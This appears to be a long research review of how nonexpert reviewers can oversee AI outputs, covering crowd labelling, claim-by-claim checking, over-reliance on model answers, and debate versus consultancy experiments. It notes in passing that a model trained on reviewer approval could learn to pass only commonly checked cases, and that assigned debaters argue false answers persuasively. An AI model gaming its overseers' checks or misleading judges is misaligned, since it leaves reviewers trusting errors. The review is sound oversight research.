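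Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used similar small choices to help people specify a website before a model builds it. Their system splits the plan into parts and asks the user to select or rank options, or to answer "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55% of requirements, compared with 36% after free conversation. The gain was smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 57% to 62%. A language model played the user in these tests, so they are weak evidence about how well people would do.

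The user in these later systems knows what the program is for, but a hired reviewer has only the written request, which is sometimes unclear. When APEL's students had to count Kyle's friends in a database with two Kyles, some wasted time guessing what the question meant. An organiser should let reviewers mark such requests as unclear and send them back to whoever made them.

Explaining the code in plain language has worked much less well than showing its results. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals descriptions of AI-written data analyses. Despite repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes, and bonuses for finding them, participants caught no flaw consistently. In one analysis, the AI looked for the levels of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales but considered only the range the company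 had already tried, and no participant objected. AI-written critiques may help people who read code or explanations, but they then have to judge the critiques as well.

Reviewers who judge a program by its behaviour also see only the cases that somebody runs. They won't notice a missing security check unless a test includes a user who shouldn't have access. A nonexpert can easily say that the program shouldn't show such a user another patient's record, but someone has to think of the case first. The organiser should choose the cases independently of the model, since a model trained on reviewers' approval could learn to write programs that look right only on the cases people usually check. Reviewers also can't judge a program's speed or the readability of its code from the output.

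*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that an operator without software training built and ran through AI agents. Some monitors measured a stand-in for the outcome that mattered, some audits failed silently, and the reported results did not show that checks were missing. An operator who sees only passed tests can't tell whether the tests cover what matters.

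### Marking visible features instead of diagnosing

In medicine, an organiser can ask reviewers what they see and leave the diagnosis to someone else. Dermatologists examine moles with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reveals structures under the skin's surface, and use those structures to decide whether a mole may be melanoma. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a crowd could identify the structures.

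The researchers began with 248 images and a standard list of 31 features. Twenty experts labelled the images, with five experts per image, and disagreed about most of the features. The researchers therefore merged the features into nine broader groups and dropped three on which agreement was very poor and clear examples were scarce. Users of a commercial labelling app then saw a tutorial and judged whether each of the other six was present. The researchers counted answers only from users who got at least 83% right on images with known answers, so this crowd had a track record, unlike most of those in the previous section. A separate group of dermatologists did the same task in the same app.

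The table shows agreement as median kappa. In the last column, the researchers compared each crowd member with the majority view of five dermatologists.

| Feature | Between dermatologists | Between crowd members | Crowd members and dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Globules (larger round spots) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Network (a grid of pigment) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
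| Regression (scar-like or peppered areas) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Blood vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

For most features, crowd members agreed with the dermatologists' majority more closely than individual dermatologists agreed with one another. This doesn't make the crowd better than dermatologists, since the majority view of five dermatologists is a more stable standard than the view of any one of them. The exception was vessels, where members of each group agreed closely with one another but the two groups agreed less with each other. Kentley and colleagues point out that the tutorial had left out several forms that vessels can take. The crowd had probably learned the same incomplete definition, and measuring agreement within the crowd would not have revealed this.

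Although the study calls its crowd untrained, 72 of the 190 users who gave their occupation were medical students and 42 were physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Two were dermatologists. The images were also unusually clear because specialists had submitted them as good examples. The study is good evidence that partly trained people who pass a test can mark broad features in good images. It had no unscreened crowd for comparison, so it can't show how much the test helped.

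Merging the features made the task easier but removed information that doctors use. "Network" covers both typical and atypical networks, and an atypical network is a warning sign of melanoma. In *Issues in Melanoma Detection*, medical students working without example images each understood "atypical network" differently, and their agreement was low at first. A crowd could check an AI report's statement that a mole has visible vessels, but checking the report's conclusion that the mole is harmless would still require a dermatologist, or at least a rule that dermatologists had written and tested.

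Nonexperts have also done fairly well at marking where a disease appears. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* (2023), McNeil, Parks and colleagues trained app users on eight images, then asked them to outline skin affected by a complication of transplants. The crowd's combined outline typically differed from the expert's by 9% to 11% of the skin area in the picture. Five people chosen for their accuracy on images with known answers were off by 9%, which was better than over thirty unselected people from the same group. The crowds were good at finding badly affected skin but sometimes missed subtle changes. Again, disagreement among reviewers did not predict which outlines were wrong.

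### Checking one claim at a time

Long answers are hard to judge partly because they mix many statements. Researchers who check AI-written text often split it into atomic facts, which *Integrative Decoding* (2024) defines as facts that cannot be broken down further. The sentence "Harry was born in London in 1980" contains two, one about the place and one about the year. A reviewer can compare each fact with a source and mark it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

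Suppose a small company asks an AI model what it would cost to leave a supply contract, because the supplier has delivered nothing for six weeks. The model replies that leaving will cost three months' charges. An organiser could split its answer like this:

| Claim in the AI's answer | What the contract states | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Either side may end the contract with 30 days' notice | Clause 8.1 states this | Supported |
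| A customer who gives notice in the first year pays three months' charges | Clause 8.2 states this | Supported |
| The contract began eight months ago | The first page gives the date | Supported |
| Leaving will therefore cost three months' charges | No single clause settles this | Cannot tell |

A careful nonexpert could verify the first three claims in a few minutes, and would notice if the model had invented a notice period. But suppose clause 8.4 lets the customer leave at once, without a fee, after a serious breach by the supplier. Then the answer is probably wrong, even though every claim about the contract is true, because it applies clause 8.2 without its exception. Reviewers who see only the claims and the clauses the model cited cannot find this error.

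In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) measured this weakness in automatic checkers. They had a language model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order, so that true statements added up to a false story. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

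FactScore splits text into atomic facts and checks each separately. Given a true summary and a false one with events in the wrong order, it scored the true one higher about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same language model did so 64% of the time when it read the whole text at once. Zheng and colleagues then built a checker that also verifies the order of events, and it outperformed the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. These were tests of software, but a person who sees the claims one by one has the same difficulty, because no single claim contains the false order.

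An organiser can recover part of what is lost by turning the connections into claims too. For a history of events, reviewers can check what came first and whether the source gives one event as the cause of another. For the supply contract, they can look for any other clause that mentions the fee or ending the contract, which would probably lead them to clause 8.4. A lawyer would still need to judge whether six weeks without deliveries is a serious breach and whether any law overrides the contract.

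In their second experiment, Virk and Liu reorganised the AI's explanations into separate steps and showed them to new participants. In one task, the AI had to find out how sales would respond to prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine participants who read the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the technical alternatives were distracting. Separate steps made little difference to most other flaws. In the first experiment, no participant had named a factor that the AI should have included but hadn't, and splitting an answer into steps can't show reviewers what it leaves out.

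### Ruling out one answer

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can rule out a heart condition but can't identify the patient's illness. The paper shows how to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from such judgments alone.

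Suppose each question has *K* options and the model answers correctly with probability *A*. For each question, the organiser knows one wrong option, drawn so that each of the *K* − 1 wrong options was equally likely to come up. When the model is right, it can't have picked the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is how often the model picks the ruled-out option, then

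*q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and therefore *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

If each question has four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 5% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. The estimate is lower than 95% because the model can avoid the ruled-out option and still be wrong. When applied to individual answers, the check catches one in three wrong answers and raises no false alarms, provided that the ruled-out options really are wrong.

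Ruling out one option gives less information than picking the right answer. Yin and colleagues' formula estimates that it takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) ruled-out options to match the precision of *n* ordinary answers, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. So the method saves money only if ruling out an option costs less than a third as much as finding the right answer.

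The estimate depends on every wrong option being equally likely to be ruled out, which no longer holds if reviewers choose the option themselves. They will tend to reject the silliest option, which the model also seldom picks. If a model that is right 85% of the time picks that option on only 1% of questions, the formula gives an accuracy of 97%. If reviewers instead reject the most tempting wrong option, and all of the model's errors fall on it, the formula gives 55%.

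Yin and colleagues avoid this by choosing an option at random and asking whether it is the answer. A reply of no rules out that option, while a yes gives the organiser the full answer. The organiser can combine both kinds of reply in one estimate.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more than one might expect. Suppose reviewers wrongly rule out the correct option on 4% of questions, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with 85% accuracy then picks the ruled-out option about 8% of the time, and its estimated accuracy falls to about 75%. An error rate of 4% is realistic even for easy material. For *CLImage* (2023), crowdworkers saw everyday pictures with four randomly drawn labels and picked one that did not fit. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) puts their error rate at 3.93% on one set of pictures. It also reports that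 they used the different labels fairly evenly, perhaps because the random draw left them little choice. An organiser could measure the error rate by including questions whose answers are already known, and then correct for it.

Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options in their tests from existing answer keys, not from human reviewers, so the tests confirm the mathematics but not that people can do the job. On a set of medical exam questions, three accuracy estimates, each from 300 ruled-out options, averaged 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On a broader set of exam questions, the average was also close, but the three estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The method did worst on a small set of company reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries. Ruling out one option of 16 gives little information.

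The method also assumes that each option has a specialist who can judge it. Nonexperts might replace the specialists if a supplied document settles the question, such as a leaflet stating that a drug is unsuitable for children. But the organiser would need such a document for every option. If reviewers often have to reply "can't tell" and the organiser drops those replies, the remaining options will mostly be easy to reject. The model probably avoids those too, so its accuracy will again look better than it is.

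## Showing reviewers the model's answer

After finding a question that nonexperts can answer, the organiser must decide whether to show them the model's answer before they give their own. Seeing it can save them time by pointing to the relevant facts, but a reviewer who simply adopts the answer hasn't checked it. In most experiments where the model had more knowledge than the reviewers, those who saw its answer were about as accurate as the model alone, so hiring them would have added little accuracy.

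### An early success and a simpler explanation

The best-known exception is the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model and better than they did alone. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level, and the other did the five-minute reading task described earlier. After the researchers set aside the top scorer on each task, four people answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it.

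| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants saw the model's answer only if they asked for it. Some first asked for facts and definitions, and one explained that this avoided getting "primed into believing false answers". Participants could also reset the conversation and ask again, to see whether the model would contradict itself. After each question the researchers revealed the correct answer. Reviewers of real work would not have this feedback, but participants' accuracy rose by less than one point between the first and second halves of the work.

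On the exam questions, confidence rose even more than accuracy. Participants stated an average confidence of 54% when working alone and 80% with the model. When the four people's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the gain on exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. Those who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not in the reading task, where nobody could know the answer in advance.

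As a rough calculation, suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. They would score about 57% alone. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 75%. Bowman's participants got almost exactly these scores, yet the person in this example never has to find a flaw in anything the model wrote. This strategy catches an error only when the reviewer already knows the answer, so it will help less as models learn more of what reviewers know.

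The transcripts don't prove that participants worked this way. People probably send more messages about hard questions, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if every message helped a little. A better test would use questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know.

### Two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues ran two such experiments. The first, whose catch rate appeared earlier, recruited 192 workers from Prolific, an online research panel. Participants gave their own estimate, questioned GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. They couldn't use the web and typically spent about seven minutes on a question. The instructions included tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model. The participants still scored lower than the model, at 71% compared with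 75%.

The reviewers did show some judgment, because they moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The average shift would have taken a person who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 82% when it was right. When it was wrong, the shift would have taken them to about 69%, so they would still have chosen the wrong answer.

The second experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had completed a short trial of the task conscientiously, but didn't select them by accuracy, so the freelancers had no track record in the sense used here. Most had no professional experience or advanced study in medicine or law. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions, divided equally among contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered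 36 of them correctly. For each question, participants followed these steps.

1. They read the question and set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always. Half the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had suggested they research to check its answer.
3. They set the slider again.
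4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and recorded their screens.
5. They set the slider for the last time.

The researchers also hired ten people who did the research without ever seeing GPT-4's answers.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer | 74% |
| People who saw its answer and its suggested questions | 73% |
| Ten people who never saw its answer | 73% |

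The suggested questions didn't help. In the first of two waves of participants, people who received them did slightly worse than those who didn't, 72% against 74%. One reason may be that many of the suggestions were poor. Specialists who examined the ones that came with GPT-4's wrong answers judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a nonexpert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, the researchers found that participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after 20 minutes of research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But an organisation that relied on reviewers' confidence would have trusted some errors more after the checking than before.

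The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored the same as everyone else, so working alone seems not to have improved their accuracy. Their verdicts could still be much more useful. A reviewer who always agreed with GPT-4 would score 75% but flag none of its answers. If the ten people's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, they would disagree with 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. Over 48 questions, they would flag about 18 answers, and nearly half of those would be wrong, compared with a quarter of all GPT-4's answers.

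The true catch rate was probably lower than 73%, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Even 73% is only 2.7 times the false-alarm rate, and overruling this model would require a ratio of at least three. The reviewers' disagreement would therefore be a good reason to ask a specialist, but not to reverse the answer.

The group is also too small to support firm conclusions, and the researchers added it outside the randomised experiment. Its members differed far more in accuracy than the other participants did, so the average could easily have been several points higher or lower with ten different people.

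Both experiments used models that are now old and questions with only two options. A reviewer of real medical advice has to notice an error without seeing the correct answer beside it, which is probably harder. The researchers say their results apply to the simple methods they tested and may not hold where checking is easier.

The pattern has held with at least one newer model, however. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 Prolific workers and used GPT-5-mini, a model from 2025. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, which matched the model's score. They gained 17 percentage points where the model's answer was right and 5 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

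Older research suggests when to expect this. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems made decisions or produced content together. When the people were better than the AI at the task, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Organisations hire nonexpert reviewers mostly for tasks where the AI is better than the reviewers.

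### Why checking can make people surer of a wrong answer

Two habits of mind probably contribute. The first is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They argued that people whose attention is stretched save effort by not verifying what the machine tells them, so the bias is worse when the work is demanding. This would apply to a nonexpert reading about evidence law, who has a great deal to think about.

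Confirmation bias is a more general tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight than information that doesn't. Automation bias could explain why participants moved towards GPT-4's answer when they read it, and confirmation bias could explain why they moved further after their research. Many wrote that they had trusted the answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who had backed a wrong answer, explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

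This kind of search fails because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. In the earlier supply contract example, the model cites a clause about cancellation fees and misses another that lets the customer cancel for free. A reviewer who looks up the first clause will find it as the model described and may feel reassured. To find the error, they would have to ask what the contract would contain if the model were wrong, and look for that.

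It isn't clear that all of this is bias. A person who can't judge a question but knows the model is usually right will score best by agreeing with it. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Deferring to the model makes sense for someone who wants the right answer, but it is useless to an organisation paying for a check. The instructions should therefore ask reviewers to report what they found and let them say they can't tell.

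Seeing an AI answer makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested 3,132 people on hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The questions were chosen because the AI model nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the experiments without rewards for accuracy, people who could use the AI were right on 9% of questions, compared with 28% for those who couldn't, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right.

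The effect was just as strong when participants saw the advice without asking for it, as reviewers would on their screens. But the participants had little reason to suspect that the AI was so unreliable, and the researchers note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI's advice is usually right. If the effect also occurs in reviewing, an organiser who shows the model's answer could lose most of the "can't tell" replies that would have sent cases to a specialist.

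Seeing the model's answer also sways specialists, so hiring people with credentials would not remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made a numerical estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and then revised their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether or not this made them more accurate, and the AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure.

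### Judging first, or never seeing the answer

Having reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the model's may reduce over-reliance, but it isn't enough to prevent it. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this helped, and Bowman and colleagues cite one in which teams did worse when the AI answered first. But in both of Recchia's experiments, participants gave their own estimate first and still moved strongly towards the model. Because every participant estimated first, the experiments can't show whether doing so helped a little.

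The order of the steps may matter. Participants made their first estimate before doing any research, and in the first experiment those estimates were barely better than chance, so participants had little reason to defend them. An organiser could instead have reviewers do the research and record a verdict before seeing the model's answer. None of these experiments tested that order, but it would give the organiser an independent verdict even if reviewers later changed their minds.

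Recording a reviewer's first verdict also lets the organiser measure how much the reviewer defers to the model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's figure. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. On known-answer items, the organiser can calculate the switch fraction separately for right and wrong model answers, and if the two fractions are equal, the reviewer isn't telling right answers from wrong ones.

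Hiding the model's answer altogether is a stronger remedy, and it works best when the question makes sense without the answer. For example, a reviewer can read a lease and write down the notice period, which software then compares with the AI's summary. Finding an answer without help takes longer than checking one, and can be much harder. Hiding the output may be impossible for a long piece of advice or a program, since the output is what needs checking.

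When reviewers have to choose between specific answers, the organiser can hide which one the model prefers by removing labels and putting the answers in random order. The order matters because Xu's participants tended to settle on the first of the model's two suggestions even when the second was correct. Recchia and colleagues add that reviewers may guess which answer is the model's, and that the guess alone could influence them. A fluent, detailed answer beside a clumsy one would be easy to identify as the model's.

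### Showing evidence or both sides

An organiser can also show reviewers the material a model found but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Prolific workers judged whether each sentence was accurate, some without help and others with different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The comparison below covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the lowest confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

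| What workers saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from it | 71% correct | 62% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

Showing workers everything helped most when the fact-checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain. Showing them only search results and quotations raised their overall accuracy from 69% to 73%, without making them less accurate on sentences the fact-checker got wrong. When the researchers used these workers' majority verdicts for the low-confidence sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest, total accuracy was 91%, compared with 88% for the fact-checker alone.

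Quotations no longer helped in a later round, when workers from the same pool had more practice and scored 83% unaided on the full set of sentences, up from 75%. Showing these workers the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were alone. Reviewers selected by track record should be at least as good as these workers, so a display that helps average workers may make them less accurate. The organiser should test any display on the people it has selected and repeat the test as they improve.

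Showing arguments for both answers had mixed results. In Recchia's first experiment, half the participants read GPT-3.5's case for each option before they questioned it. They scored 73%, not significantly below the model's 75%, while the others scored 69%, significantly below it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on their first estimates, but people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. These made up a quarter of the questions, so if the arguments made no difference to the rest, the overall gap of four points implies that reading them raised the catch rate by about 16 points.

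This is the most encouraging result in either of Recchia's experiments, and it fits the idea that people overlook the other side unless somebody presents it. But the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that produced it, so the result needs repeating. The arguments also made participants more hesitant, so they moved less towards the model's answer in general. Because the model was usually right, this made the probabilities they stated less accurate on average.

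Jain and colleagues also showed some workers two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, and the researchers think workers may have ignored both. A single argument seems to be a poor aid. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people were right 51% of the time before hearing one expert argue for one answer and 49% afterwards, whereas full debates improved accuracy.

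### Paying for right answers

Bonuses might persuade reviewers to check more carefully, but Recchia's experiments are a weak test of this. In the first, half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and it made no difference to their accuracy. But the bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 became much more accurate on similar questions by imitating a participant's way of questioning, not on whether the participant's own answers were right, and nobody earned it.

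In the second experiment, the later wave of participants could earn $15 for each correct answer. Those who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74% in both waves, and participants in the later wave still grew more confident in wrong answers after their research. The researchers had also changed some of the instructions between waves and hadn't assigned people to waves at random, so a small benefit from the payment could have gone unnoticed.

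Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to gain ten cents for each right answer and lose ten cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. When bad AI advice appeared automatically, the bonus raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of questions people declined from 1% to 7%. People who never saw the advice were right 27% of the time with or without the bonus, so removing the advice improved accuracy much more than paying people did. If a model is usually right, however, hiding its answers would also deprive reviewers of useful help. An organiser can find out which effect is larger by giving two groups of reviewers the same items with known answers and showing the model's answers to only one group.

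## Debates and critiques as help for reviewers

Reviewers who see a model's answer tend to look for evidence that supports it. An organiser can have a second model look for evidence against the answer, either by arguing for a different one in a debate or by pointing out flaws in a critique. Debates have helped people most when the debaters could quote from a document that the judges hadn't read. They have helped less when the judges lacked knowledge of the subject, as nonexpert reviewers usually do.

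### How a debate runs

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used rules that several later experiments adapted.

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and states how likely each one is. Each debater has one of the answers to defend, assigned at random.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the source text. Highlighting shows the judge which words are genuine quotations.
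3. The judge replies with questions or doubts and new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The first debater responds, then the second. The judge sees both responses at the same moment, because a debater who is lying often takes longer to write.
5. The judge asks for another round or ends the debate. The final probabilities are the verdict.

Judges received hourly pay regardless of their scores, but competed on a leaderboard. A judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate. This rule rewards judges for admitting doubt. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 80% sure can expect an average score of −0.72 by reporting 80%, but −1.34 by reporting 99%, because a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The penalty encourages judges to stop once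 they no longer expect to learn much. A debater's score depended only on the probability the judge gave to the debater's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

### Why a false answer should be harder to defend

A debater with a false answer has to make claims that are consistent with each other and with the evidence. The opponent needs to refute only one of them, and can pick the weakest. A debater who expects this should avoid claims that the opponent can refute, so training models to win debates should also train them to tell the truth. As Michael and colleagues note, this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

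In the earlier supply contract example, an opponent would have a reason to quote clause 8.4, the exception that the model missed, so the reviewer wouldn't have to find it. But the model could reply that the exception doesn't apply, and the reviewer would still need a lawyer to settle that narrower question.

Researchers usually test whether the opponent matters by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A model that chooses its own answer is usually right more than half the time, so these comparisons don't show how reviewers would do with ordinary AI advice. Open consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it defends, is closer to real reviewing, but the experiments with human judges described below all assigned the answers.

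### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

The earliest of these experiments is reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). People wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer to questions about long texts. Reading both arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text answer the questions correctly.

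In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then added a round of counter-arguments. They hired 32 freelancers as judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, so these judges had a track record, unlike those in the other debate experiments described here. Judges had up to five minutes per verdict to consult the text and some extracts from it. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Without the arguments, they were right 75% of the time and wrong 17% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The extracts themselves had improved accuracy in the earlier experiment, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations can help reviewers when a model's full reasoning doesn't.

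Changing the scoring had a clearer effect than the arguments did. Parrish and colleagues first set the scoring so that judges benefited from answering only if they were at least 60% sure, then raised this threshold to 75%. Among judges who read the full exchange, abstentions rose from 7% to 22% and wrong answers fell from 21% to 13%. About half of the extra abstentions therefore seem to have replaced wrong answers, which makes these abstentions good cases to send to a specialist.

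Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the text from the judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Before the debate, judges could do little more than guess. Afterwards they were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The debaters and judges were mostly students from a university debating team and members of the research team, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary reviewers. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate did no better than consultancy.

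Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, showed that debates between models could work too. They used similar stories and had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, from which software picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Judges who could ask questions during a debate were no more accurate than those who read a finished one, although Irving and Askell had suspected in 2019 that judges needed to ask questions.

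Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The researchers deliberately did not use the correct answers to select judges. Irving and Askell had hoped for this kind of filter, but without results from the rejected judges, nobody can tell how much it helped. The judges also practiced for several weeks before the main test.

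The judges' mistakes suggest how to improve debates. Judges most often reached the wrong verdict because the debater with the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing quotations badly. Michael and colleagues likewise traced 46% of their judges' errors to evidence or arguments that the honest debater had missed. In a third of the errors, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or just after changing sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

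Better debaters should therefore make debate more reliable. When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

### Why the hidden text matters

When debaters argue about a story the judge hasn't read, the judge lacks information but can understand it once it's shown. If the question is whether a character boards a ship, one quotation may settle it. The debaters in effect search the text for the judge, and each has a reason to find what the other left out. A nonexpert reviewer often has the information but doesn't understand what it means. The whole medical record may be on the screen, but the reviewer doesn't know that a kidney result makes the recommended dose unsafe. An opposing debater can point to the result, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it matters.

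These experiments are therefore better evidence for checking a summary of a 200-page contract than for checking advice about a rash. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates where the judge can trust the quotations, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story. In medicine, published guidelines could supply trusted quotations. But a reviewer who reads a verified quotation saying that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy might not know whether another guideline overrides it.

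The experiments also assume that the organisation can't rely on the model's own answer. A language model that could read the stories scored 92.5% on questions like those in Khan's experiment, more than the human judges scored after a debate. An organisation that trusted the model to answer honestly would do at least as well by accepting its answer as by holding a debate. Debate is more useful when a model may be misleading people, or when two models disagree and nobody knows which is better.

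### Debates about facts the judge doesn't know

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a task closer to medical reviewing. They asked 68 people whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as a claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They chose participants for their views about the disease, not for their accuracy; half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given them.

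Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy. Consultancy did the most harm to judges who started with the right answer. Only 49% of them still had it after a consultant argued against it. Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. Their Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities (lower is better), was 0.23 after debates and 0.34 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25.

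The most direct evidence on nonexperts comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues. It extends a paper accepted at the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 judges, recruited through Prolific without regard to expertise. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, relying on what the model already knew rather than on a document hidden from the judges. They argued for three rounds of up to 100 words each about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

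One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States had banned them, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that it had funded early research and then decided the idea was not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could dismiss this, but any other judge had to choose between two confident accounts with no source to check.

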